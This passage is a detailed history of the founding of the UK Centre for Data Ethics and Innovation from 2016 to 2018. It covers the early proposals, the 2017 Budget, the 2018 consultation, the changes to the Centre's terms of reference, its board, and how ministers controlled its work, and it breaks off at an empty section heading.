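# The founding of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2017–2018

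## From the first proposals to the 2017 Budget

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, or the Centre) was a British government body that advised on the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Philip Hammond, announced it in the Budget of 22 November 2017, and it opened on 20 November 2018 inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). It had no power to make or enforce rules. Explaining the decision in November 2018, the UK government argued that existing law already provided the essential foundations for dealing with new uses of data, but that the state lacked a permanent way to identify where the country needed clearer guidelines or new regulation.

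MPs had first asked for such a body nearly two years before the 2017 Budget, and the one ministers announced differed somewhat from their proposal.

The Budget is the Chancellor's main yearly statement on tax and spending, and governments also use it to announce new institutions. A new body usually has a sponsoring department, a ministry that funds it, often lends it staff and answers for it in Parliament. The Centre's sponsoring department was DCMS. A select committee is a group of MPs from several parties who examine one area of government, take evidence from outsiders and publish recommendations. The government replies in writing but need not accept them.

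An advisory committee is a group of outside experts appointed by a government department to advise it. It has no legal existence of its own, and the minister who sets it up can close it or change its task without asking Parliament. A body with a statutory footing is harder to remove, because an Act of Parliament provides for its existence, its duties and any powers it has. One example is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that enforces data protection law. The Centre began as an advisory committee, and much of the later argument was about whether it should stay one.

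### The Council of Data Ethics

The first proposal came from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in *The big data dilemma*, published on 12 February 2016. The report examined how government and business were using datasets too large or too complex for ordinary methods. The MPs were mostly enthusiastic, citing an estimate that big data could add £216 billion to the economy over five years, but they worried that public distrust would get in the way. Their example was care.data, a programme for bringing patients' health records together, which had been delayed. They wrote that the government could not risk a second failure.

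The ICO already policed data protection, but the committee wanted another body because of the evidence on consent. Organisations could re-use personal data years after people had handed it over, with no clear trail of permission, and could sometimes re-identify individuals by combining anonymous datasets. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics told the MPs that obeying the law did not by itself make a data project ethical, since people cannot foresee every later use when they first agree. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society added that regulation always lags behind new technology. He hoped that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, would take a lead on the ethics of big data, and wondered whether Britain needed something like the existing US council on the subject.

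The committee took up both suggestions. It recommended that the government establish a Council of Data Ethics within a research institute, the Turing Institute, rather than a ministry. The council would deal with the legal and ethical difficulty of balancing privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit. The MPs asked for "appropriate terms of reference" but left the drafting to others. They did not specify whom the council should advise, nor did they call for an Act of Parliament to create it.

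The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 26 April 2016. Ministers agreed with the proposal for independent oversight but promised only to "consider how a Council for Data Science Ethics should be established". The council would address key ethical challenges and offer research and "thought leadership" on data science in every sector. Ministers considered the Turing Institute "well placed to play a leading role". They also noted that parts of government already had their own arrangements, such as the committee that gave the National Statistician ethical advice on the use of data for research. They argued that the council would have commercial benefits, because clear guidance would let data science develop faster and give the UK a chance of a global advantage, an argument ministers returned to in 2017.

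The press reported this as a decision. In *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data*, Robertson (2016) wrote in the trade title Civil Service World that the government was to set up the council, and that people expected it to sit within the Turing Institute. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, said she was pleased that ministers had accepted its call. The trade group techUK, which represented more than 900 technology companies, saw an opportunity for the UK to lead the world. But in the government's own wording, ministers had committed only to thinking about how to set up the council, and had given no budget or date.

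### A commission, a steward and no date

The Conservatives made the next proposal in their manifesto for the general election that Theresa May called for June 2017. The manifesto, which The Spectator's *2017 Conservative Manifesto* (2017) reproduces in full, promised an expert "Data Use and Ethics Commission" to "advise regulators and parliament on the nature ..." and on how to prevent its abuse. The commission would also help the government develop principles and rules to give people confidence in how their data was handled.

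This was a more protective body than anything ministers had described in 2016. The pledge appeared in a passage about making Britain the safest place in the world to be online, next to a promise of a new data protection law. The commission was to advise regulators and Parliament, which could act on a warning about abuse even if ministers preferred not to. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the party still made the commercial argument, recalling that Britain had led the world in regulating embryology thirty years earlier and predicting that good governance of data would likewise attract the right businesses. The comparison slightly overstates the commission's powers, because embryology has a statutory regulator that grants and refuses licences, whereas the commission would only have given advice.

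In the same paragraph of the manifesto, the Conservatives also promised to put the National Data Guardian for Health and Social Care, an official who watches over the use of patients' data, on a statutory footing. They made no such promise for the Data Use and Ethics Commission. The omission was evidently deliberate, and it bears on the later dispute.

In June 2017 the British Academy and the Royal Society, the national academies for the humanities and social sciences and for the natural sciences, published a joint report on the management and use of data. As the British Academy later described it, they called for a national body "to steward the evolution of the data governance landscape". They wanted the body to be independent of government and industry. It would have to review the laws, the regulators and the working habits of everyone who holds data as technology changed, including any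 gaps between regulators' remits, rather than only give opinions on particular abuses.

The Conservatives lost their majority in the election but stayed in office. On 10 July, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, asked when the government would set up the commission it had pledged (Hansard, 2017). She said the technology world would not wait, noting that parents were scrambling to hide their children's location from a new Snapchat feature and that Vodafone was using robots to screen job applicants.

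Lord Ashton of Hyde, a junior minister at DCMS, gave no date. He said the government wanted to consult first and consider the academies' report, and aimed to "update our thinking later in the year". Pressed on whether the commission would involve children in its work, he said it could, but conceded that ministers had "not yet been specific about the structure, function and remit of the commission". Two months after the manifesto, the government still backed the idea but treated every detail as open, including whether the commission's audience would be regulators and Parliament, as the manifesto had stated.

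Baroness Grender, a Liberal Democrat, asked Ashton whether the commission would cover machine learning and the development of algorithms. He answered that data ethics went well beyond the privacy questions in the coming Data Protection Bill, and gave artificial intelligence as an example. He also said that the exercise was "not specifically a regulatory thing", although regulation might come out of it. The Centre that opened in 2018 did cover AI and was not a regulator.

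The exchange is also the best evidence of what happened to the Council of Data Ethics. Ashton did not mention the council, and instead offered the government's support for a plan by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, to establish an independent convention on data ethics. The foundation's four partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society and the Turing Institute, which ministers had thought well placed to lead a national council little more than a year earlier. Most probably the council never came into being. Ministers seem to have dropped it without an announcement, while its purpose passed partly to the promised commission and partly to the foundation's convention. The Budget that autumn fits this reading, since the Treasury called the new Centre a "world-first advisory body", which would have been an odd claim if a council with much the same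 job already existed.

### The Budget of 2017 and its wording

In October 2017, before the Budget, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who was soon to run AI at Facebook, published *Growing the AI Industry in the UK*, an independent review usually known as the Hall-Pesenti Review. Unlike the earlier documents, it was a plan to help the industry grow. It made proposals on the supply of skilled people, access to data and the institutions that support AI.

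The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017) covers both the Centre and the response to this review in a single paragraph. The Centre was to "enable and ensure safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation" in AI and other "data-driven technologies", and to work with "government, regulators and industry to lay the foundations for AI adoption". The paragraph also includes estimates that adoption might be worth up to £2,300 a year to each household by 2030 and increase GDP by 10%.

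The manifesto had proposed a commission on data use and ethics to advise regulators and Parliament, while the Budget announced a centre for ethics and innovation to advise regulators, government and industry. The manifesto pledge was in a passage on safety, but the Centre appeared in the Budget's chapter on productivity, a few lines above a grant for start-up companies and a fund for video games.

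The money needs some care, because the figures lie close together:

- The government promised "over £75 million" to carry out key recommendations of the Hall-Pesenti review. This included early work on data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data under agreed rights and responsibilities. None of it was for the Centre as such.
- The Centre's own funding was £9 million over three years, or about £3 million a year. The Budget document gives no separate figure for it.
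- The Budget's table of costs has a line for technology, AI and geospatial data, with £70 million in 2018–19 and £75 million in 2019–20. That line pays for a bundle of measures, and its second figure only happens to resemble the sum for the review.

Journalists who read the document closely distinguished the Centre from the review, as UKAuthority did in *UK to get national advisory body for data and AI*. The £9 million was modest by the standards of the same Budget, which gave £10 million to a new fund to help regulators develop novel approaches and £40 million a year for two years to the work of a new Geospatial Commission. The Commission would oversee the public bodies that hold map and location data.

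The first reactions were friendly and came largely from organisations that had asked for something similar. Alun Evans of the British Academy was pleased that the government was creating what he called a "Centre for Data Ethics", and linked it directly to the academies' call for a steward. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2017) also gave the academies' recommendation part of the credit, and the foundation looked forward to hearing more about the body's remit and scale. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a statement from Stephen Cave, executive director of its sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, who was delighted that Britain would have the world's first national advisory body for artificial intelligence. Evans was welcoming a body for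 the governance of data, while Cave was welcoming one for AI. The announcement was vague enough to fit both descriptions, so their welcome was not much of an endorsement of any particular design.

The announcement's phrase about laying "the foundations for AI adoption" could also be read less favourably, as putting adoption ahead of ethics. If the Centre's task was to prepare for the adoption of AI, the government had already assumed that AI should be adopted, and ethical advice could affect only how.

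Much of the paragraph in the Budget fits that reading. The Treasury put figures only on the benefits of adoption, and nothing in the paragraph suggests that the Centre might advise against a use of AI. But the sentence before the phrase in question puts "safe" and "ethical" ahead of "ground-breaking". A shorter government brief on the day's announcements also described the Centre as a body for "safe, ethical innovation" and did not mention adoption. The phrase may therefore have been a Treasury flourish, natural in a document about growth, rather than a settled statement of purpose. Nobody outside government could have known this in November 2017, because ministers had not published terms of reference for the Centre.

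Later that month the UK government published a white paper, a formal statement of planned policy. *Industrial Strategy* made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges", fields in which the government would try to give the country a leading position. It called on businesses, researchers and government to invest in these technologies, encourage their adoption and "set standards in secure, trusted use ...". Ethics was one part of this programme for growth, and ministers hoped the Centre would supply it.

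The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with industry worth up to £0.95 billion, followed on 26 April 2018. In a statement to Parliament that day (Parallel Parliament, 2018), the government again spoke of a prize of 10% of GDP by 2030. The deal describes the Centre both as separate from it and as part of it. In the foreword, written jointly with Hall and Pesenti, two Cabinet ministers said that AI had to benefit everyone, so the government was establishing the Centre "in addition to this Sector Deal" to advise on the ethical use of data. In the summary a few pages later, the deal itself establishes the Centre, along with an AI Council of leading figures from business and universities and an Office for Artificial Intelligence to carry out policy.

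The difference seems small, but it bears on whether ethics or adoption would come first. A body separate from a deal with industry can criticise the deal more easily than one that is part of it. The deal also blurred the division of labour, since companies were to discuss "data ethics" with the government through the AI Council while ministers were creating the Centre to work on the same subject. By then peers and MPs had already tried to write a data ethics body into the Data Protection Bill. DCMS did not publish draft terms of reference and ask the public what the Centre should do until June 2018.

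## What the Centre was asked to do, and how the consultation changed it

DCMS held a public consultation on the Centre from 13 June to 5 September 2018. On the opening day, the department named Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data company Dr Foster, as the Centre's first chair, according to WiredGov's *Consultation on Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched* (2018). Ministers had therefore decided to create the Centre before the consultation began, and DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) described a body for which they were already recruiting staff. They asked eight questions, covering the Centre's role, partners, activities, themes, first projects, legal status, dealings with the public and how it should report.

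DCMS received 104 written responses, according to *Government publishes response to its consultation*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. They came from technology companies such as Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as from medical charities, regulators and the privacy campaigners medConfidential and DefendDigitalMe. Six organisations also hosted roundtables: the Turing Institute, the Confederation of British Industry, the innovation charity Nesta, techUK, the UK Regulators Network and the consumer group Which?. DCMS summarised the answers and replied to them in its formal response of 20 November, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). Several respondents published their own submissions, so readers can check parts of the summary against the originals.

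### Three functions and six themes

DCMS proposed three functions for the Centre. One was to "analyse and anticipate", which meant finding gaps in law and regulation, preferably before they did harm. The Centre would commission research, review existing rules and watch for new technologies. Taylor gave MPs an example in February 2019 (Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). He planned to review advertising and media rules for gaps in their coverage of microtargeting, the use of detailed personal data to decide which message each person sees online.

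To "agree and articulate best practice" meant helping organisations behave well where the law did not specify exactly how, through voluntary codes, training or accreditation schemes. Taylor gave the example of biased software. The Centre would work out with its partners what evidence an organisation should produce to show that a system treats people fairly, and whom it should consult, so that banks and recruiters did not each invent a different test.

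The Centre was to "advise on the need for action" by publishing recommendations to government and giving regulators expert support. It could, for example, recommend that ministers clarify how product liability law applied to software. Hall and Ordish (2018), writing for the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, said in *Consultation response* that this was uncertain, so consumers could not tell whether they would get compensation if faulty software injured them.

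DCMS also listed six themes for the Centre's projects. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the professional body for people who assess risk for insurers and pension funds, went through them in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation consultation* (2018). Its insurance examples make most of them easier to grasp:

- Targeting is the use of data to work out how people behave and what will influence them. An insurer that can tell which customers never shop around could charge the loyal ones more.
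- Fairness concerns the bias that software picks up from past data. Insurers may not set prices directly by gender or ethnicity, but a profile drawn from social media could act as a proxy for either.
- Transparency is about whether anyone can explain a decision, such as a premium that comes out of an algorithm rather than a list of risk factors.
- Liability is about who answers for the harm an autonomous system does. After a crash involving a self-driving car, it might be the owner or the software manufacturer.
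- Data access covers the ways organisations share data. DCMS had data trusts in mind here.
- Intellectual property and ownership includes the question of whether the data a device gathers about a customer belongs to the customer or the insurer, and whether the customer can take it to a new provider.

Respondents broadly accepted the list of themes, though some wanted a different emphasis. The British Academy and Royal Society observed in a joint submission that the themes included many problems but few opportunities. Hall and Ordish urged the Centre to work on familiar problems that AI makes worse, rather than on whether an autonomous system might count as a new kind of agent in law. Ministers already partly agreed, having written in June that many of the issues were not new. The group behind the Hub of All Things, a personal data store, wanted ownership to come first, arguing in *Response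 to Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) that a person's rights over the same data depend on where it is held. The group had an interest in that answer because its product gives individuals legal ownership of their own database.

DCMS kept all six themes and said the Centre might add others, provided they bore directly on governance and regulation. One of the eight questions had asked the public what the Centre's first projects should be, but the government chose them before DCMS published its response. In the autumn Budget of 2018, the Treasury commissioned the Centre to study how data shapes people's experiences online and how algorithms can produce biased decisions. The public's answers may have had some influence, since respondents did suggest political campaigning and automated recruitment. Both studies went ahead, and the Centre's *Two year review* later counted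 them among its main work, along with a project on sharing public sector data.

### An adviser without powers

Ministers argued that the Centre should not be a regulator because Britain already had regulators for the sectors that use data and AI. They also argued that rules are often needed for a particular use of a technology rather than for the technology itself. Financial regulation, for instance, already included safeguards for trading algorithms. Any new power would therefore probably belong with an existing regulator, and the Centre would advise on gaps in regulation.

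Most respondents agreed. The academies thought a regulatory role might deter organisations from dealing with the Centre at all. The Royal Statistical Society, which had campaigned for a Council for Data Ethics since 2016, put more emphasis on rules. In its own summary, it stressed the importance of regulation and called for a new code of practice, because a fairly small group of technology companies held immense amounts of data.

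The sharpest objection came from Labour MPs on the day of the launch, when the digital minister, Margot James, made a statement to the House of Commons, published as *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). Liam Byrne, for the opposition, said that a body that only wrote voluntary codes would not stop data breaches or keep algorithms from turning old injustices into new ones. Chi Onwurah described a dating service that favours short relationships so that customers come back, a taxi service that charges more when a phone's battery is low, and a recruitment service that puts men first for better-paid jobs. She said such cases "do not require ethical investigation; they require regulation and enforcement", and asked when that would come. James answered that the government was working on a white paper and that later legislation might cover some of the examples, in effect conceding that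 the Centre would not deal with them.

Onwurah's objection is strong on the taxi fares, where the practice is plain and the only question is whether to forbid it. It is weaker on recruitment, where sex discrimination was already unlawful but an employer who buys screening software may not know that it favours men, and a regulator may not know what evidence to ask for. Taylor made much the same point to MPs in February, when he asked whether buyers of such software had proper assurances that it was free of bias. Research on that question could make enforcement easier, but a regulator would still have to be willing to act, and the Centre could not compel one to.

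### Ethics and innovation in one body

DCMS justified giving one body both aims with a version of the commercial argument from 2016, that stronger ethical guidelines would lead people to trust data and AI, and that this trust would help responsible innovation to grow. It accepted that the Centre might sometimes have to "clarify any trade-offs", but it also warned that over-regulation would stifle innovation, and wrote of "an ethical imperative" not to constrain innovation inadvertently. On that reasoning, holding back a useful technology was itself an ethical failing, which made it easy to see the two aims as compatible.

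Some business respondents thought the proposals gave too much attention to ethics and too little to innovation and the needs of companies of different sizes. The IFoA asked more mildly that the Centre not focus exclusively on "firefighting". Charities, campaign groups and academics doubted that the Centre could effectively challenge unethical practice while keeping close links with industry. The British Academy and Royal Society approved of the twin aims but said there was sometimes a tension between them. The ICO quoted the government's argument about trust and said it matched the ICO's own approach.

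In November DCMS held to its position and called ethics and innovation "mutually supporting objectives". It agreed that the Centre should watch for conflicts of interest, especially over data sharing, and that the benefits and risks of using data fall on different people. In such cases the Centre was to bring the different views together and look for solutions. This was a reasonable answer to the businesses, but a promise to bring everyone together hardly answered the charities' question of whether a body that relied on companies' cooperation would criticise those companies.

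The argument continued in the Lords on 21 November. According to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), Lord Ashton, the DCMS minister who had handled the subject in 2017, now accepted there was a tension but called it "a good tension for the centre to consider". The Labour peer Lord Maxton said the Centre's name was the wrong way round, because innovation would drive the ethics.

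Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve, an academic philosopher who sat as an independent, saw the same tendency and was uneasy about it. At a meeting the evening before, she had seen "how readily innovation drives ethics". She said that questions about innovation mattered greatly but were not the only ones. She wanted rigorous ethical analysis, and dismissed "data ethics" as an ultimately meaningless phrase, since ethics is about what people do. Ashton agreed completely and pointed out that the government had put philosophers on the board as well as technical people. That met her request for rigour, at least partly, but did not address her worry that innovation was driving ethics. If ethical discussion starts only when somebody has a new product to launch, it will be limited to questions about that product, and nobody may ask whether to build it at all.

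The Centre later took a firmer line than its department, DCMS, which had treated ethics and innovation as complementary. CDEI's *Creating an environment for ethical innovation to thrive* (2020) states that innovation has to be "ethical innovation, or none at all", which makes ethics a condition of innovation.

### A crowded field

Many respondents feared that the Centre would repeat the work of existing bodies. In the Commons, Byrne counted it as the thirteenth regulator or adviser with some oversight of the internet, and the Conservative MP Philip Hollobone asked which public body the minister would abolish to make room for it. James told him that the Centre met a new and growing need.

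The ICO had the most clearly defined remit to protect. In *The Information Commissioner's response* (2018), the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, pointed out that the Data Protection Act 2018 already gave her office a specific duty to advise government on protecting people's rights when organisations process their data. DCMS wanted the Centre to be "the authoritative source of advice" to government on the governance of data and AI, so the two roles overlapped on personal data. Denham asked that the Centre's role not affect her own, and that the Centre consult her office while drafting recommendations. She also noted that DCMS had already committed the Centre to developing frameworks for data sharing, although the Act required her to prepare a code of practice on the same subject and some practitioners already found the rules complex.

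She did see room for the Centre, for example where data is completely anonymous and data protection law may not apply, but its use can still significantly affect people. She also proposed that the Centre join her office and the advertising regulator in running a citizens' jury on the use of data in political campaigns, in which members of the public would hear evidence and deliberate. In its summary, DCMS reported the general wish that the Centre should work with regulators and avoid duplicating their work, but left out the point about the ICO's legal duty to advise.

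Health organisations had a similar concern. The Academy of Medical Sciences, in *Response to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's consultation* (2018), listed bodies that already approved research on people, advised on access to NHS records or regulated medical products that rely on data. It could not see how the Centre's work on innovation would relate to the Turing Institute's. It also could not see how the Centre's search for emerging issues would fit with that of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that grew out of the Nuffield Foundation's planned convention on data ethics.

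The Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) was content with the Centre's role and suggested only "modest" changes to the draft terms. It proposed that government and regulators handle the issues that were easy to identify, while the institute worked on long-term research and public deliberation. The British Academy and Royal Society suggested nearly the same split, but both were partners in the institute, so their view was not fully independent. The split fits awkwardly with the Centre's horizon-scanning task, which DCMS kept.

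The government's other two new bodies, the AI Council and the Office for AI, were easier to tell apart from the Centre on paper, since the Council was to promote the sector's growth and the Office was to serve as the Council's secretariat. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, still asked what formal mechanisms would coordinate all three with the ICO, and whether the Centre or the ICO would advise the NHS on using health data in AI. Ashton replied that the Council was more concerned with carrying out the sector deal than with ethics, and that he expected the Centre to produce memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements about how bodies will work together. DCMS likewise told the Centre to use a strategy due by spring 2019 to explain its place. Ministers thus left the Centre to settle the boundaries between the bodies, although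 it was the newest and had no authority over the others.

James's answers in the Commons suggest that, apart from the risk of duplication, the Centre might have little role in many of the subjects MPs cared about most, because other bodies already covered them. When MPs raised market power, she said it was a matter for the competition authority. She referred a question about children to the chief medical officer and the Children's Commissioner. Asked about political campaigning, she pointed to the ICO's work, although the ICO had asked for the Centre's help with that subject.

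### The draft and final terms of reference

The June draft of the Centre's terms of reference lists thirteen tasks under the three functions, and the final November version lists fourteen.

| Function | Draft, June 2018 | Final, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse and anticipate | Commission research on ethical and economic implications | Same |
| | Review regulation for gaps and barriers | Same |
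| | Engage industry, civil society, regulators and the public in consultation and dialogue | Consult regulators, industry, public bodies and civil society |
| | No separate line | Engage citizens and consumers to understand their attitudes |
| | Scan the horizon for new technologies | Same |
| Agree and articulate best practice | Coordinate standards and codes with industry and other stakeholders | Same, naming public service providers and consumers as well as industry bodies |
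| | Set high-level ethical principles | No such line |
| | Respond to and shape international debate on standards | Same |
| | Develop legal frameworks for using data and AI | Identify and assess frameworks for sharing data |
| | Consider ways to build data users' capacity | Advise on ways to build their capability |
| | Explore technological approaches to key challenges | Investigate how useful such approaches are |
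| Advise on the need for action | Identify steps to keep law, regulation and guidance up to date | Same |
| | Publish recommendations to government | Same, adding "through policy and legislation" |
| | No such line | Identify chances to influence international agreements |
| | Give regulators expert advice, naming the ICO and the competition authority | Same, without naming any |

DCMS wrote that it had made "limited changes", mostly to clarify existing functions and to strengthen the Centre's reporting and recommendations. It did not explain why it had removed the line on ethical principles. It may have done so because a number of respondents wanted the Centre to build on values and principles already in British and international law. Taylor seemed untroubled by the loss. He told MPs in February that others had done a lot of work on principles and that the Centre's job was to ask what they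 meant in practice. The deletion left it unclear whether the Centre would produce its own ethics framework for use across many sectors. Under the draft, the answer would have been close to yes. Clement-Jones asked about this in the Lords, but Ashton did not answer in the chamber.

The change to "legal frameworks" was partly a correction. An advisory committee cannot make law, and in the body of the consultation paper DCMS had written only of "frameworks". But the government also narrowed the subject from all uses of data and AI to data sharing. Even there, the Centre would now only identify and assess frameworks, whereas in June DCMS had committed it to developing them. The ICO's warning about its own code may have contributed. By contrast, the Hub of All Things group had called even the draft activities "too passive" and urged the Centre to develop new legal and regulatory instruments itself.

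The new line on citizens adds less than it seems to, because the draft already included the public in "consultation and dialogue". The British Academy and Royal Society had asked for public dialogue to be more prominent, and the Academy of Medical Sciences wanted it to be a specific objective. DCMS gave citizens their own line, but its purpose was to understand their attitudes, and DCMS dropped the word "dialogue". It also rejected a suggestion that the Centre run large education campaigns. Taylor said that, with £2.5 million for the year, the Centre would concentrate on listening to the public. The line on international agreements was a real addition, and many respondents had asked for such work.

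"Limited" is a fair description of the changes. The three functions and all six themes survived, and much of the wording stayed the same. The government's account of the changes as clarifications is less fair, because they included removing a task. Under the best practice function, the changes mostly shifted the Centre's work from making things towards assessing them and giving advice. Since the Centre had no legal powers, publishing a set of principles might have been its best way to influence companies directly, without waiting for ministers to act.

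## How the Centre worked inside its department

DCMS set the Centre up in November 2018 as one of its own advisory committees and staffed it with its own civil servants. The Centre therefore had to be in London, although some consultation respondents wanted it nearer the technology hubs elsewhere in the country. The chair answered to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of DCMS, for the Centre's performance. Ministers called this the pre-statutory phase, a trial period before the legislation they then planned, and promised that the Centre would work independently in the meantime. Its independence depended on how far ministers and officials could steer its advice, from the choice of subject to the government's reply.

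### A part-time board

Ministers had named Roger Taylor as chair in June. DCMS's *Huge boost to UK's data capability* cited his experience of leading advisory bodies. He told the Science and Technology Committee on 5 February 2019 that he spent two or three days a week on the job and another one or two on his role at the exams regulator Ofqual.

Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State, appointed eleven other members after an open competition and announced them in DCMS's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. Luciano Floridi was a philosopher of information at Oxford. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, and Baroness Rock sat on the Lords committee on AI. Dame Patricia Hodgson had chaired the communications regulator Ofcom, and Adrian Weller researched machine learning at Cambridge and the Turing Institute. The members from business included Kriti Sharma of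 the software company Sage, Richard Sargeant of ASI Data Science, and Edwina Dunn, founder of the customer data company Dunnhumby. To judge by the posts DCMS listed, nobody came from a privacy or civil liberties group, although campaigners had been among those who doubted that the Centre would challenge companies.

The members' terms ran for two years from 26 November 2018, though Dame Glenys Stacey, the chief inspector of probation, started later. Lord Ashton, speaking for DCMS, expected members to work two to three days a month, which he called a very large commitment. Taylor and the staff therefore did most of the daily work.

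The board first met on 10 December. According to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes*, the members agreed that two thirds of them made a quorum and that a simple majority of the quorum could make decisions, so five votes could be enough. Everyone then had to support the decision, and a member who wanted to take a different position in public had to tell the chair or the secretariat first. The board chose to publish its agendas and minutes but not its papers, so that staff could give candid advice. DCMS had asked for open meetings "where possible and practical", and the board planned an open session at about two meetings a year.

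### Choosing the subject

In June DCMS proposed that the chair set the Centre's direction while working "in dialogue" with the Secretary of State. A stricter rule in November required the chair to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State, which gave the minister something close to a veto over subjects. Ashton assured peers that the minister would not control what the Centre said once he had agreed the work programme.

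Taylor told MPs that at the start of each year the board would approve a letter to the Secretary of State proposing a programme. After the two sides had discussed it, the board would also have to accept the final version. The Secretary of State could ask for a new subject at any time, and the Centre would respond once it had established that it could do something useful. These arrangements were part of a framework agreement, which the Centre drafted jointly with its sponsor team at DCMS. The board discussed the draft on 31 January 2019, but CDEI's minutes show that ministers had to give final approval.

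Much of this came too late for the first year. HM Treasury's *Budget 2018* (2018) announced the reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias on 29 October, four weeks before the board members' terms began. Ashton mistakenly told the Lords that the two projects came from "last year's Budget", which would mean 2017. His department had dated both to 2018 in its response the day before, and CDEI's page on the targeting review gives the month as October.

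Taylor said the projects had come out of discussions between the Centre, the Treasury and DCMS, and he seemed content with them. At that stage "the Centre" can only have meant Taylor and the staff. But an independent board might well have chosen the same projects. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation publishes interim reports on online targeting* (2019), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, described targeting and fairness as the two consultation themes that needed immediate attention. Taylor also believed that the MPs questioning him had recommended the work on bias.

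The Centre's work programme for 2019–20, its first full year, allocated about half of its resources to the two commissions, roughly 25% each, compared with 15% for identifying the most important opportunities and risks in data-driven technology and 10% for short projects on live issues (CDEI, 2019). The board approved the programme on 6 March, and Taylor then sent it to the Secretary of State, who agreed it.

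The Centre's two-year strategy, published that month, set out nine questions for choosing later subjects, about matters such as urgency, likely impact and public concern (CDEI, 2019). The last was how far the work fitted the priorities of DCMS and the wider government. A board that considers this beforehand is unlikely to propose many subjects that a minister would want to refuse.

### From investigation to report

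The targeting review was to cover online advertising, personalised recommendations and the ordering of news feeds. Staff planned public dialogue exercises to find out which uses people understood and accepted. The bias review was likely to cover financial services, local government, recruitment, and crime and justice. It would concentrate on characteristics that the Equality Act 2010 protects, such as sex and race. The Centre also hoped to support technical methods for detecting bias that would work across all four sectors.

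A small group of board members steered each review, and the groups planned to meet about every six weeks. Dunn, Hodgson, Stacey and Weller steered the review of targeting, and Sargeant and Sharma steered the review of bias, with Weller in a secondary role. This meant that people from the data industry were overseeing inquiries into practices close to their own business. They knew the subject, but the arrangement risked conflicts of interest. The chair asked for declarations of interest at the first three meetings, and the only declaration made was about a communications contract.

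The board showed some independence over the scope of the targeting review. In January it repeated that it wanted to keep political campaigning in the review, although Margot James had pointed MPs to the ICO on that subject.

Outsiders could also hold up an investigation. Taylor told MPs that the Centre could not audit the algorithms of banks or police forces itself, so it depended on their co-operation and on how fast they wanted to work. It had no power to demand information. When the MP Darren Jones asked what would happen if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to help, Taylor said the Centre could only make the refusal public. He said he had met no resistance so far, but that it was early days.

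Ministers had less control over finished reports. Neither the consultation paper nor the final terms of reference gave them a right to alter or block one. The Centre published both interim reports in July 2019 as planned, but the final reports were late. It had promised the targeting report by December 2019 and published it in February 2020. The bias report, due in March 2020, came out at the end of that year.

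### The government's reply

Between June and November 2018, DCMS changed the rules on what happened to the Centre's advice.

| | Proposal, June 2018 | Final version, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's reply | Once a year | Within six months, for "substantive" recommendations |
| Reporting to Parliament | The Centre reports regularly on whether regulation is adequate | The Centre sends an annual report to the Secretary of State, who lays it before Parliament |
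| Overall assessment of how the country governs data | Once a parliament | At the end of the pre-statutory phase, then periodically |
| Publication of advice | On delivery to government, with exceptions for national security | Reports made public, with no timing given |

DCMS said it had strengthened its proposals, and this was mostly true of the part about the government's reply to the Centre's recommendations. Under the June plan, ministers might have taken up to a year to reply. Ashton said the new time limit applied to every department, but DCMS did not say who would decide which recommendations were substantive.

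The board still thought six months was too long to wait for a government response. Its members understood that select committees got one within three months, and they asked staff to seek the same from DCMS. In 2016 the Science and Technology Committee had published the government's reply to *The big data dilemma* within eleven weeks of the report. In its March strategy, the Centre said the government was bound to respond publicly but gave no deadline.

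The changes to how the Centre would report to Parliament were less clearly an improvement. Respondents had repeatedly asked for it to report there, and an annual report was at least a firm commitment. But the report would now go through the minister, and laying it before Parliament meant only presenting it formally to both Houses. Its subject had also changed. The plan in June was for the Centre to tell Parliament whether the regulation of data and AI was good enough, but the annual report would cover the Centre's own recommendations, activities and progress. The question of whether regulation was good enough was left to the overall assessment, which Taylor expected to deliver in 2020. He said this too would reach Parliament through the Secretary of State.

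If ministers missed the deadline or rejected the advice, the Centre could only complain. Taylor told MPs that he would not hesitate to complain, and that an independent adviser had to be able to tell the government what it had failed to do or should not have done.

The later record on the two reviews is mixed. On 1 July 2021 Oliver Dowden, by then Secretary of State, attached updates on both to a letter thanking Taylor for his work (DCMS, *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor*, 2021). He said the targeting review had significantly informed online safety policy, and pointed to consultations and announcements since its publication, including a draft Online Safety Bill. On bias he mentioned, among other things, a new forum in which regulators would examine algorithms together. Dowden did not call the letter a formal response. If it was one, it came about seventeen months after the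 targeting report, nearly a year past the six-month limit, but was at most slightly late for the bias report. The Centre's advice may well have influenced policy in the meantime, as Dowden said, but the six-month rule was meant to produce a clear answer to each substantive recommendation.

### The first budget and strategy

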